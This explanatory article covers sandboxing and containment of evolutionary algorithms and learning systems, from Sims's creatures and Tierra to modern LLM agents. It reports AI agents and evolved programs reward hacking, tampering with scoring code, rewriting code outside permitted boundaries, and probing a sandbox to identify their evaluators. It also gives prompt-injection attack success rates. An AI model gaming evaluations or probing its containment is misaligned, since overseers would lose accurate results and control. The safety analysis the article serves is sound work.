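# How evolutionary algorithms and learning systems are sandboxed, and where containment fails

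## What an optimiser is and why it surprises its designers

An optimiser is a process that generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to generate better ones. The two main kinds are evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs or designs over many generations, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to the rewards it earns. Engineers use optimisers when they can recognise a good solution but cannot write one down, as with the gait of a walking robot or the problem-solving skills of a language model.

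Because nobody writes the candidates by hand, researchers don't know in advance everything the code will do. They therefore often run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change, use or contact. How much a sandbox helps depends on what goes wrong.

### The loop

TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a school handout that follows an example of Goldberg's, sets the task of finding the number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is 31, so a reader can check the algorithm's progress at each step. Each candidate is a string of five binary digits representing a number x. The fitness function, the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score, is x². The first four strings are random.

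| String | x | Score (x²) | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |

The algorithm draws four parents by a weighted lottery, in which a string's chance is its share of the total score. This draw leaves out the string for 8 and picks the string for 24 twice. To vary the strings, the algorithm pairs the parents at random, cuts both members of a pair at the same random point and swaps the tails. A cut after the fourth digit turns 01101 and 11000 into 01100 and 11001, and a cut after the second turns 11000 and 10011 into 11011 and 10000. The average score of the four rises from 293 to 439, and the best from 576 to 729. Another round raises the average to 585 but leaves the best at 729.

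That last round also shows how the search gets stuck. To reach 31, which is 11111, it needs a candidate with a 1 in the third place, and only one of the original four had it. That candidate's descendant scored 144 and left no copies, because the procedure chooses which strings to copy based only on their current scores. Cutting and swapping the remaining strings can't bring the digit back, but mutation, an occasional random flip of a digit, can.

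Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern with a different source of variation. The thing in training is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) for choosing actions, and the variation comes from letting the policy choose partly at random. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) sets out a common version for language models, group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer earns a reward r, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

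A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

That is the whole comparison, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, in limited steps. It updates a single model each round instead of maintaining a population. Evolution strategies apply the randomness to the model's weights instead. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, added random noise to the weights of language models with billions of parameters, scored each altered copy, and moved the weights towards the noise that had scored well. This worked with only thirty altered copies per round.

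A language model can also supply the variation. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and code usually provided by the user runs and scores each new program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, stress that these mutations are edits informed by the logic of the parent program and by the user's advice, "not random character flips". In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a single script with one model call per round broke ten records for packing circles, at a cost of $28.

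A better way of generating variations finds high scores faster, but the loop still keeps whatever scores highly. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their runs. When the scoring code tested a condition only at sample points but the mathematics required it everywhere, the search sometimes settled on constructions that exploited the gap.

### Creatures that fell over

In the x² example the score is the goal, but usually the score only stands in for the goal. Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) describes breeding several hundred creatures at a time, each built of simulated blocks, for tasks such as swimming and moving over land. Their bodies and control systems evolved together. The most successful creatures survived, and the program copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to fill the next population.

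*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues) describes Sims's first attempt to evolve creatures that moved on land. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs, or perhaps a snake-like crawl, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid. They started upright and turned their height into speed by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

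This solution suited the fitness function well. A tall body starts each trial with potential energy that it can turn into speed by falling, and the function scored speed regardless of its source. The solution was probably also easier to find than a working gait, which needs joints, forces and timing to be right at the same time, whereas a tower mostly needs height. Lehman and colleagues argue more generally that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler for evolution than achieving what the measure stands for.

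Sims fixed this by changing the trial and leaving the bodies alone. Each simulation first ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass reached its lowest point. Movement counted only after that, so a tower no longer scored for falling over.

Such repairs do not always work the first time. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the height of their centre of gravity, and sometimes got motionless towers. Krcah then scored the height of the block that had started lowest. The next winners were long poles with a heavy head, which tipped over and swung their feet into the air. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that practitioners usually arrive at a working fitness function through this cycle of exploit and patch.

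Even a rarely found loophole matters, because the algorithm breeds from the candidates that exploit it. One lucky tower in a population of hundreds can therefore shape later generations. The same holds when language models write the candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single cheating program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, spread through the population and make the rest of the search effectively meaningless.

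### What counts as a surprise, and how often it happens

Sims's creatures come from the best-known collection of such cases, by Lehman and colleagues. They define surprise broadly, as observing an outcome that differs significantly from the experimenter's expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Even people who wrote every line of an algorithm can be surprised by it, because the only way to learn what many programs will do is to run them. Readers tend to underrate the surprise, because an exploit looks obvious once somebody has explained it.

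The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to digital-evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. From these they chose 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and made the contributors co-authors of the article, which the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020. They sorted the stories into four groups:

- **Misspecified fitness functions**, where the score rewards something other than what the experimenter had in mind. Sims's towers belong here, as do digital organisms that halted their replication whenever a test measured it.
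- **Unintended debugging**, where candidates profit from a fault in the software or hardware, such as an error in a physics simulator.
- **Exceeded expectations**, where the solution is legitimate and better than anyone thought possible. A simulated six-legged robot, set to walk without its feet touching the ground, turned over and walked on its elbows.
- **Convergence with biology**, where evolved forms resemble natural ones, such as soft robots that gallop rather like horses.

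So at least half of the scheme has nothing to do with failure. The same search produces both the tower and the elbow-walker, and a designer who ruled out every unforeseen solution would lose much of the reason for running an optimiser.

The collection shows that many kinds of surprise happen, even to competent people, but not how often. The organisers asked for striking stories and picked the best of them, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what practitioners intended to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way" in which digital evolution surprises them, but this is a judgement from experience. Surprises are also underreported because, as Lehman points out, experimenters tend to regard a failed fitness function as their own mistake and fix it before the real experiment.

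Measuring how often systems reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing what the score stands for, requires a known number of runs. Recent tests provide this for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line, in repeated steps towards a goal. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where the tasks contain planted shortcuts, seven agents hacked at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), the audit flagged most runs on one task, but no agent hacked in any run on a set of competition mathematics problems. The opportunity a task gives to hack matters at least as much as which agent is tested. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against pooling rates from different studies. It recommends that each report state what it counts as one case, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent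 runs there were, how the judges decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

The kind of optimiser may also matter. Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers without any added penalty, and found that reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward while evolution strategies did not. They suggest this is because evolution strategies improve a group of slightly different models together, which is harder to fit to a narrow loophole. This is plausible, but one comparison is weak evidence for it, and older results show that evolution strategies can exploit loopholes too. A University of Freiburg team used them to train a player for the Atari game Q*bert, and it exploited a bug to score nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

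### Three failures, and the one a sandbox is for

People use "cheating" and "reward hacking" for problems that need quite different remedies. We need two more terms to tell these problems apart. The host is the real computer, with its operating system, on which the sandbox runs. The evaluator is the code, data and machinery that run a candidate and compute its score. Whether the evaluator sits inside the sandbox with the candidates or outside it matters a good deal.

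A candidate can score well without doing what its designers intended, even if it stays in its sandbox, tampers with nothing, and is scored by an evaluator that works exactly as written. Sims's towers did this. So did a program in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), where the task was to evolve a rule for choosing which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space runs short. The evaluator never checked that the list of kept items matched the permitted length, and the search produced a program that did no real selecting.

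A candidate can also interfere with the evaluator. In one program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct outputs, after which the scoring code gave it and its peers perfect scores. The fitness function may have stated the goal well, but it no longer determined the score. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, guards against tampering and empty passes separately. It protects the grader by limiting what the agent's code may read and write, and it uses stricter checks to guard against empty passes. In a page-layout task, for example, an element earns credit only if all its values are right, so a program that always outputs the most common value fails.

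Finally, a candidate can affect the world outside the sandbox, for example by altering files on the host or contacting another machine. Such an effect is an escape if the designers meant to prevent it. An escape need not raise the candidate's score and can simply be a by-product. Lehman borrows a standard example of such a side effect, in which a robot knocks over a vase on its way to the right destination.

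A sandbox is designed to prevent escape, and it may do nothing about a score that misses the designer's intent. Sims's creatures would still have fallen over if he had run the evolution on an isolated computer, because the fault was in the fitness function, which would have been running there too. Conversely, a correct fitness function does not keep a program off the network. Interference with the evaluator falls between these two problems, and a sandbox helps prevent it if it separates the candidate from the scoring code.

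*Evo-Bench* (2026) describes a present-day arrangement of this sort. A language model tries to improve the software through which another model works on its tasks. It has a command line and web access inside its own sandbox, and it may read the expected answers because it needs them to diagnose failures. It can write only to the software it is improving and to a workbench. The scoring code stays on the host, where the model cannot reach it. This protects the scoring code, but a model with web access can still search for the benchmark's answers. Cutting the connection was not an option because some of the tasks are search tasks, so this problem needed a separate control.

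Lehman notes that while evolution stays in simulation, reward hacking may waste little more than the experimenter's time and effort. Sims's creatures could only exert forces at their joints, so they had no way to open a file or send a message. A candidate that is an ordinary program, or an agent with a command line, can do both unless someone has restricted it beforehand.

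## Deciding what the sandbox must prevent

Restricting a candidate beforehand means deciding what to restrict. One procedure for this comes from Tierra, a system in which the biologist Thomas Ray bred self-copying programs on a virtual computer, a software interpreter for an invented instruction set. In 1995 Ray was planning to spread Tierra over computers at many institutions. Ray's safety statement for the plan, *Containment*, mentions that Sun Microsystems had hired Tsutomu Shimomura, the security expert who tracked down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review it. Ray (1995), in *1995 Tierra Workshop Report*, records three questions that Shimomura raised:

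1. What do the designers want to accomplish, and what do they want to disallow? The answer is the security policy.
2. What do they think the system does? The answer lies in the design and the code.
3. What does the system really do? Answering this takes testing.

Shimomura separated the last two because it can be very hard to prove that a system does what its designers believe. The third question stayed open at the workshop. Ray had collected offers of 130 computers from seven institutions, mainly so that Shimomura would have a running network to experiment on. Ray (1995) reports in *A network experiment* that Shimomura did not want to experiment on it during the workshop.

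### The policy, the design and the test

A policy can be a short table. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*, a guide to running coding agents, lists what an agent has inside its sandbox, such as the project's own files and limited network access. It also lists what the agent lacks: the host's running processes and other files, and any secrets it hasn't been given. *Evo-Bench* needs a separate list for each of its two models. The model that works on the tasks gets an unchangeable copy of the software, the tasks with their answers removed, and an empty workspace. It cannot see the tasks held back for the final test or the notes of the model that improves the software.

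Such lists are easier to write with the possible harms in mind. A candidate can damage the host, for instance by deleting files. It can flood other people's computers with traffic or run code on them. It can also leak data, waste processor time and money, or produce false results that somebody then relies on. The most important harm varies from run to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) names accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern when testing agents in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025). The Tierra workshop concluded that security depends on what is acceptable to the people whose computers are involved, and that the documentation should tell them the risks so they could decide.

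A run can have a sensible policy and still go wrong if nothing enforces it. This is how the do-nothing selection rule from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* came back in a longer run. The policy let a language model rewrite the code that scored items in memory, but not the code that selected them. The designers marked this boundary with comments in the file and mistakenly believed that OpenEvolve, the software running the evolution, enforced it. OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file, and its standard instructions never told the model about the boundary. At round 1,073 of 1,500, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7. By round 1,264, it had been replaced by a program with rewritten selection code, which scored 95.6 because it discarded nothing. Rejecting edits outside the boundary would have taken about ten lines of code.

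In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026), AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that could connect only to language models, through internal proxies, and asked it to learn whatever it could about its situation. The agent used details of the sandbox's configuration to identify the institute by name, infer an employee's full name and reconstruct a timeline of research projects. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. A list of forbidden files would not have prevented this, because the clues were in the sandbox itself.

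### Ranking setups by reach

How much of this work a run needs depends first on its reach, which is everything a candidate could affect if it did the worst thing the setup allows.

| Setup | What a candidate can do | What to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Supply numbers to a fixed program | False results; values that make the program run too long |
| Programs in a restricted language | Combine the operations that the language offers | The same, plus faults in the interpreter |
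| Evolved source code | Anything that the process running it may do | Files, network connections and the scoring code as well |
| Agent with a command line | The same, and it can look around and change its approach before anyone scores it | All five harms, including leaks that take several steps |

In the second row, safety depends on the interpreter. *Containment* describes Tierra's programs as "nothing but data" on any real machine, which is true as long as the interpreter does only what its designers think it does.

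Designers can limit what a system is able to change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of language models that write systems software, recommends letting the model make limited edits instead of rewriting whole programs, because this gives it fewer ways to cheat and leaves less for the evaluator to catch. The OpenEvolve case shows that something also has to enforce the limit.

Candidates may also be able to reach further than their behavior in a run shows. The best rule in the memory-selection project came from a 25-round run in which evolution only adjusted weights, from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and gained about 0.2 points. The result looks like parameter tuning, but the same kind of setup allowed the rewrite at round 1,264.

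Agents that edit their own code belong at the far end of the ranking. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that a bad edit can persist in an agent's descendants. Its experiments ran in containers (groups of processes with a restricted view of the system) with no network access and read-only access to the host's files. The paper calls for a safety review before anyone gives such agents a wider range of actions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) and *Hyperagents* (2026) describe similar isolation and add time limits.

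### How long a search takes to find a flaw

Whether any candidate uses its reach depends partly on how many candidates the optimiser tries. Suppose that the sandbox has a flaw and that a random candidate triggers it with probability p. One candidate misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and N independent candidates all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

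P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, 10,000 tries give a 1% chance of at least one success, and a million tries give a 63% chance. A million tries is not many for an evolutionary algorithm, since a population of 1,000 makes that many in 1,000 generations.

The formula also shows how little a clean trial proves. If p were one in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 candidates would still pass without incident 37% of the time, and a full run of a million would then trigger the flaw about a hundred times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle this problem for language models, which answer far more queries in use than in testing. They give each query its own probability, so that the formula becomes

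P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

They then estimate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that only counts failures gives no forecast when it finds none.

A flaw that raises the score also spreads. If its carriers double in number each generation, one becomes 1,024 after ten generations, enough to fill a population of 1,000. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, work out a more exact figure for a common scheme in which the algorithm repeatedly draws two candidates at random and breeds from the better one. The best candidate takes over a population of n in about

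log₂ n + log₂(ln n)

generations, or 13 when n is 1,000. The doubling slows down because carriers increasingly meet other carriers in the draw, and after ten generations they make up about 64% of the population. Both figures assume that the carrier has the best score, that bad luck does not eliminate it at the start, and that mutation and recombination leave the relevant code intact. An escape that adds nothing to the score gets no such help from selection.

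The formula for first finding the flaw assumes that tries are independent and that p is fixed. Evolution doesn't fit these assumptions well, because each candidate is a variation on its parents. A population that has drifted close to a flaw will trigger it more often than random candidates would.

Using an average for p causes a different error. If nine of ten sandboxes are sound and the tenth has a flaw that a candidate triggers once in 100,000 tries, the average p is one in a million. That average implies a 63% chance of triggering the flaw within a million tries in a sandbox picked at random. The real chance is 10%, which is the chance of picking the flawed sandbox, where a million tries will almost certainly trigger the flaw. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows more generally that averaging over unequal difficulties overstates what repeated tries will find. It also warns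 that the formula does not cover tries that change in response to earlier ones.

A language model's tries do change in this way. The model can read the code it is changing, error messages, and the scores of earlier programs, and it has learned from training how software tends to fail. Random edits would almost never produce a working rewrite of a function, but a language model may produce one on its first attempt. A value of p measured on random candidates is therefore almost no guide to p for a language model's candidates, and the model's p can change during the run.

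Adaptive attempts do not always succeed more often than the formula predicts. In attacks that tried to slip malicious instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 0.1% succeeded on a single attempt and 5–6% within 100 adaptive attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). The formula predicts about 9.5% for 100 attempts. A plausible reason is that targets vary in difficulty, and attacks on some may almost never succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes a similar slowdown, seen when language models try the same problems many times, to problems on which each try has almost no chance of success. It is safer for a designer to assume that a language model will find any flaw within its reach.

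### When the world contains something to break

Evolutionary researchers could mostly ignore such questions because, as Lehman argued in 2019, their simulated worlds were so bare. In a typical experiment, a simulated wheeled robot drives around an enclosure with walls and perhaps a light switch. The robot can't damage itself or anything important, so harmful side effects are "often impossible by definition". Researchers had good reasons to keep these worlds bare, since richer ones are harder to model, take more computation to simulate and are often irrelevant to the question under study. Even when researchers moved an evolved controller to a real robot, they tended to copy the bare simulated world, run the robot once and watch it closely.

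The good safety record therefore reflects the test worlds and is weak evidence about what the same algorithms would do elsewhere. Once a robot shares an office with people and vases, the fitness function has to penalise damage, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot might break. Even a complete list would not make the search safe, because a robot that learns from penalties has to break a vase before it can learn not to, and a random mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe. The experimenter also can no longer freely try a fitness function, see it fail and patch it, as Sims did with the falling towers.

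Lehman suspects that some human oversight is unavoidable here. Learning what is unsafe seems to require either an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of every kind of danger, or an overseer who steps in before harm happens.

The ranking by reach is incomplete because it considers only what a candidate can do inside a computer. Tuning a few numbers is harmless in a simulated maze but may cause harm when the numbers steer a heavy machine. An agent with a command line can also damage things on an ordinary computer from its first action.

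### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Together, these trends can easily increase the risk. If an agent fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as great.

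Some precautions mainly make harm less likely. Anthropic's coding agent at first asked users to approve its actions, but they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. An automatic check now makes many of these decisions, but it still misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Other precautions limit the damage. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or the model. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting the environment first and steering the model's behaviour second.

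Access is hard to limit because it also makes agents useful. Anthropic argues that people lose more and more by leaving capable agents unused, and that this strongly favours adoption, provided that developers can make the products safe. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because the possible damage was too great. A cap also depends on designers understanding what they have permitted. In one case, a permitted connection to Anthropic's own service let a user's files out of a sandbox that was otherwise working as designed.

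Evaluators vary the strength of the sandbox with the task. AISI's June 2026 engineering guide recommends matching containment "to the risk of the work". AISI's sandboxing toolkit grades isolation separately for the tools an agent may use, the host and the network. For high-risk tests, it offers virtual machines, which run a whole operating system apart from the host's. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, documents settings for varying containment in *hardening high risk evals*. A one-line setting puts a task under strict isolation, and whoever runs the task must write down each exception, such as an internet address that the agent may contact.

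## Running candidates on an invented computer

METR's written exceptions matter because an agent's code could use any internet address left open. Some researchers avoid this problem by running candidates on a virtual computer, in a language that cannot refer to internet addresses or files. Researchers in digital evolution settled on this approach around 1990, after a computer worm had shown that it might be wise. A computer game had already used the technique.

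### From Core War to Tierra

The game was Core War, which A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in May 1984. Each of two players writes a program, usually called a warrior, and the warriors fight in a computer's memory without further help from the players. Warriors are written in Redcode, a small language that Dewdney invented. No real computer runs Redcode, so a program called MARS simulates one that does. MARS keeps an array of 8,000 memory cells and runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior loses when its next instruction cannot run, usually because the opponent has overwritten it.

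The array is a ring, in which cell 0 follows cell 7,999. If a warrior gives an address beyond the end, MARS divides it by 8,000 and uses the remainder, so an instruction to write to cell 9,378 changes cell 1,378. MARS doesn't need to check for forbidden addresses, because every address a warrior can produce maps to a cell in the array.

Programs that copied themselves already existed outside such arenas. In *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney retold stories that readers sent in after the first column. At one company, a guessing game called Animal copied itself into every user's directory until the copies clogged the disks. Richard Skrenta, a Pittsburgh high school student, wrote a program that spread to the disks of friends and a teacher, and never managed to get rid of it. Another reader, Frederick Stahl, had tried evolution with simulated creatures that lived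 in a closed stretch of memory on an IBM 650, ate numbers and made slightly faulty copies of themselves. Stahl gave up after a sterile mutant killed the only fertile creature.

In November 1988 a worm spread across the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. The worm disrupted most of the country's major research centres. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but a few changes to its code could have made it far more destructive.

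A year later, Thomas Ray was planning an experiment that might have produced something harder to remove. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, recounts that Ray wanted to evolve self-copying programs in the machine code of an ordinary personal computer. Ray meant to isolate the computer, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. But the programs would work equally well on any similar computer, so one careless or malicious person could release them. They would also keep changing, and selection would favour the versions that people found hardest to eradicate.

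Before starting, Ray went to Los Alamos to consult Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two founders of artificial-life research. They suggested simulating an imaginary computer inside the real one and giving the programs a language that worked only there. Physical barriers can at best keep a program from leaving, whereas a program written for an imaginary computer can't run without the simulation, even if somebody carries it out on a disk.

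Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives three reasons for taking this advice. The most urgent was the danger of evolving viruses or worms that would be hard to wipe out because their code kept changing. An imaginary computer can also move to new hardware when the old machine becomes obsolete. Finally, ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning almost every random change to a working program breaks it, but the designer of an imaginary computer can choose a less brittle language.

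The last reason partly undercuts the first. If ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve, evolving worms pose little threat. Ray (1995), in *Living Together*, calls such an outbreak highly unlikely for this reason, but notes that nobody had tested the assumption. The argument is much less reassuring now that language models write working changes to ordinary programs and systems such as AlphaEvolve build new programs from the best of them.

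### How Tierra works

Ray followed the advice and first ran Tierra on 3 January 1990, on a laptop. Its language has 32 instructions, each written as five binary digits. Since five digits have exactly 32 combinations, a flipped digit always gives another valid instruction. Redcode has about ten commands in some versions, but its commands include numbers, and Ray counts about 10¹¹ possible instructions across all the combinations.

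All the programs, which Ray calls organisms, share one block of memory known as the soup, which holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism has its own simulated processor, and Tierra runs the processors in short turns.

Ray wrote only one organism, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds its own beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
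2. It asks Tierra for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. Tierra gives the copy a processor of its own, and the parent asks for another block.

The first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813.

An organism finds places in the soup by matching patterns. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when run and serve only as markers, written here as 0 and 1. If a jump instruction is followed by 0001, Tierra searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, the opposite pattern, and continues from there. Ray borrowed the idea from biology, where molecules find each other by complementary shapes rather than by coordinates. Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 are these markers. Pattern matching makes programs sturdier because a jump still works after the code around it has moved. It also confines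 them, much as the ring does in Core War, because the search never leaves the soup.

Tierra creates variation by deliberately introducing faults. It flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring carry a copying error. It also flips random bits anywhere in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, and occasionally makes an instruction give a slightly wrong result.

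After about 400,000 instructions, the ancestor has some 375 descendants, which fill 80% of the soup. A part of Tierra called the reaper then starts removing organisms from the top of a queue. New organisms join at the bottom and rise as older ones die. An organism that causes errors moves up faster, while one that correctly carries out certain difficult instructions can move down. The reaper removes a dead organism's processor and memory allocation but leaves its code in the soup.

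Ray did not write a fitness function. An organism does well if it leaves many copies before the reaper reaches it, and what helps it do so depends on the other organisms. Levy reports that the Los Alamos researchers had warned Ray to expect years of work before anything evolved, but Ray never had to write a second organism.

### Parasites

During the first run, Ray saw a population of organisms only 45 instructions long, which seemed too short to copy themselves. Ray traces such an organism to one flipped digit in the ancestor. The change turned the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the organism's end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine.

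Tierra lets an organism write only to its own memory, but read and run any organism's code. Short offspring that had no copying routine could therefore still reproduce. When one searched for the routine's pattern, the search led to a neighbour's copy, and the short organism's processor ran that instead. These parasites had less code to copy, so they multiplied quickly, until they became so common that they ran short of hosts.

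Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved that got round it. Later, organisms that Ray calls hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the parasite's processor picked up the hyper-parasite's location and size, and from then on it copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the ordinary parasites extinct after about 550 million instructions. According to Levy, Ray considered the defence ironclad and did not expect to see parasites again. But the hyper-parasites then evolved into shorter forms that could reproduce only by lying next to each other and passing control from one to another. Organisms of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between two of these and captured the processor as it passed.

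Every parasite stayed in the soup, so none of them escaped. They also obeyed Tierra's memory rule, which forbids writing to a neighbour but allows running its code. Ray had hoped for ecological behaviour of this kind and was delighted. The speed is worrying for somebody designing a sandbox, because parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, and Ray's laptop ran about twelve million an hour.

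In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke describe an earlier experiment called Core World, in which Steen Rasmussen took a system like Core War and made its copying instruction faulty so that programs could evolve. As in Core War, any program could write over any other. The programs soon copied so much code into each other that none could reproduce properly, and the system collapsed. Tierra prevented this by barring programs from writing over each other.

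Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began building Avida with Chris Adami in 1993, after Adami had run into Tierra's limits as a tool for studying evolution. Avida goes further than Tierra by giving each organism a complete simulated computer, with a processor, two stacks for temporary storage and a memory that holds only its own program. This memory is a ring too, so a program that runs past its last instruction starts again at the first. To reproduce, an organism builds a copy of its program and hands it to Avida, which constructs a new computer for the copy and puts it in the population, typically in place of another organism.

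| System | Can a program write over another's code? | Can it run another's code? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core World | Yes | Yes | Programs destroyed each other's ability to reproduce |
| Tierra | Only its own memory and its offspring's | Yes | Parasites, then an arms race |
| Avida, standard design | No | No | Programs compete for places and resources |

An Avida organism exchanges numbers with its surroundings through an input store and an output store, which makes its behaviour easy to record and reward. For example, Avida can give an organism extra processor time if it reads two numbers and outputs their sum. Researchers can also take an organism out of the population and run it in a separate test environment. However, they give up the kind of open interaction that made Tierra's parasites possible.

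### "Absolute security"

Ray's argument that Tierra was safe for the computer running it did not depend on whether the soup contained parasites. In *Containment*, Ray compares the organisms with a Macintosh program, which will not run on an IBM PC, and with the figures in a spreadsheet, which do not start copying themselves. In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray (1996) concludes that the imaginary computer "provides absolute security".

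Ray is right that a Tierra organism is useless if copied to a computer without Tierra, whereas an escaped machine-code program might still run. But "absolute" is too strong, because containment depends on a faultless interpreter and on what Tierra may do on an organism's behalf. If someone adds an instruction that moves a robot arm, the arm moves in the real world, whatever language the instruction belongs to. Ray had made this point a year earlier, writing that confined organisms are not necessarily harmless and that people should restrict the devices such organisms can use.

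By then Ray was planning to give them one such device, a network. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes running Tierra in the background on thousands of volunteers' computers. On a single computer, nothing could outcompete simple organisms of 20 to 60 instructions that copied themselves quickly, so nothing more complicated evolved. A network would offer more varied conditions. Processor time would be plentiful wherever users were asleep, and organisms that could find it would do well, perhaps by migrating around the planet each day to stay where it was night.

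In this design, organisms have no direct access to the real network. To send a message or its own code, an organism executes a Tierra instruction. The Tierra software on that computer interprets the instruction and passes the data to the Tierra software on another. The organisms evolve, but the Tierra software does not mutate or copy itself, and it reaches a new computer only when somebody chooses to install it.

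An organism can propose any network address as its destination. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, Tierra replaces that address with the closest matching address of a participating computer. Every request therefore leads somewhere permitted, as in Core War's ring. The organisms also cannot access a volunteer's disk or any memory outside the block set aside for them.

Even permitted messages can do harm if there are too many of them. Ray therefore planned hard limits on how much each organism could send, "to prevent mutants from spewing to the net" (*Containment*). If the total still proved too high, Tierra could penalise organisms for using the network, so that selection would favour those that used it less. The penalty would work only on average and after some generations, whereas a hard limit would stop even the first mutant from flooding the network.

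Ray defended the design by comparing it with e-mail. The people who write e-mails are uncontrolled and sometimes malicious, but their messages cross the network harmlessly because the mail program treats them as data. The comparison also shows that the design is safe only if the receiving program correctly handles every possible input, including ones that no sensible sender would write, and evolution would produce many of those.

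### The two threats that worried the workshop

Participants in Ray's 1995 workshop discussed the fear people raised most often, that organisms would escape and run wild on the internet. They unanimously dismissed it because the organisms could exist only inside Tierra's imaginary computers. Their verdict deserves some weight, but not much. They were judging the design, and Shimomura's question about what the system really does was still open. Shimomura knew Tierra only in general terms. Ray drafted the workshop's report and thanks eight participants for their comments, but not Shimomura or Julia Menapace, the two people listed as attending for security.

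Two other threats came up in the discussion, both from people. Shimomura pointed out that a large Tierra network would amount to a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world, and that someone might try to take it over. An outsider could write and release an organism that reproduced well and also did the outsider's calculations. Its copies might ruin the experiment by crowding out everything that had evolved there. They might also use volunteers' computers for work the volunteers objected to, such as breaking codes.

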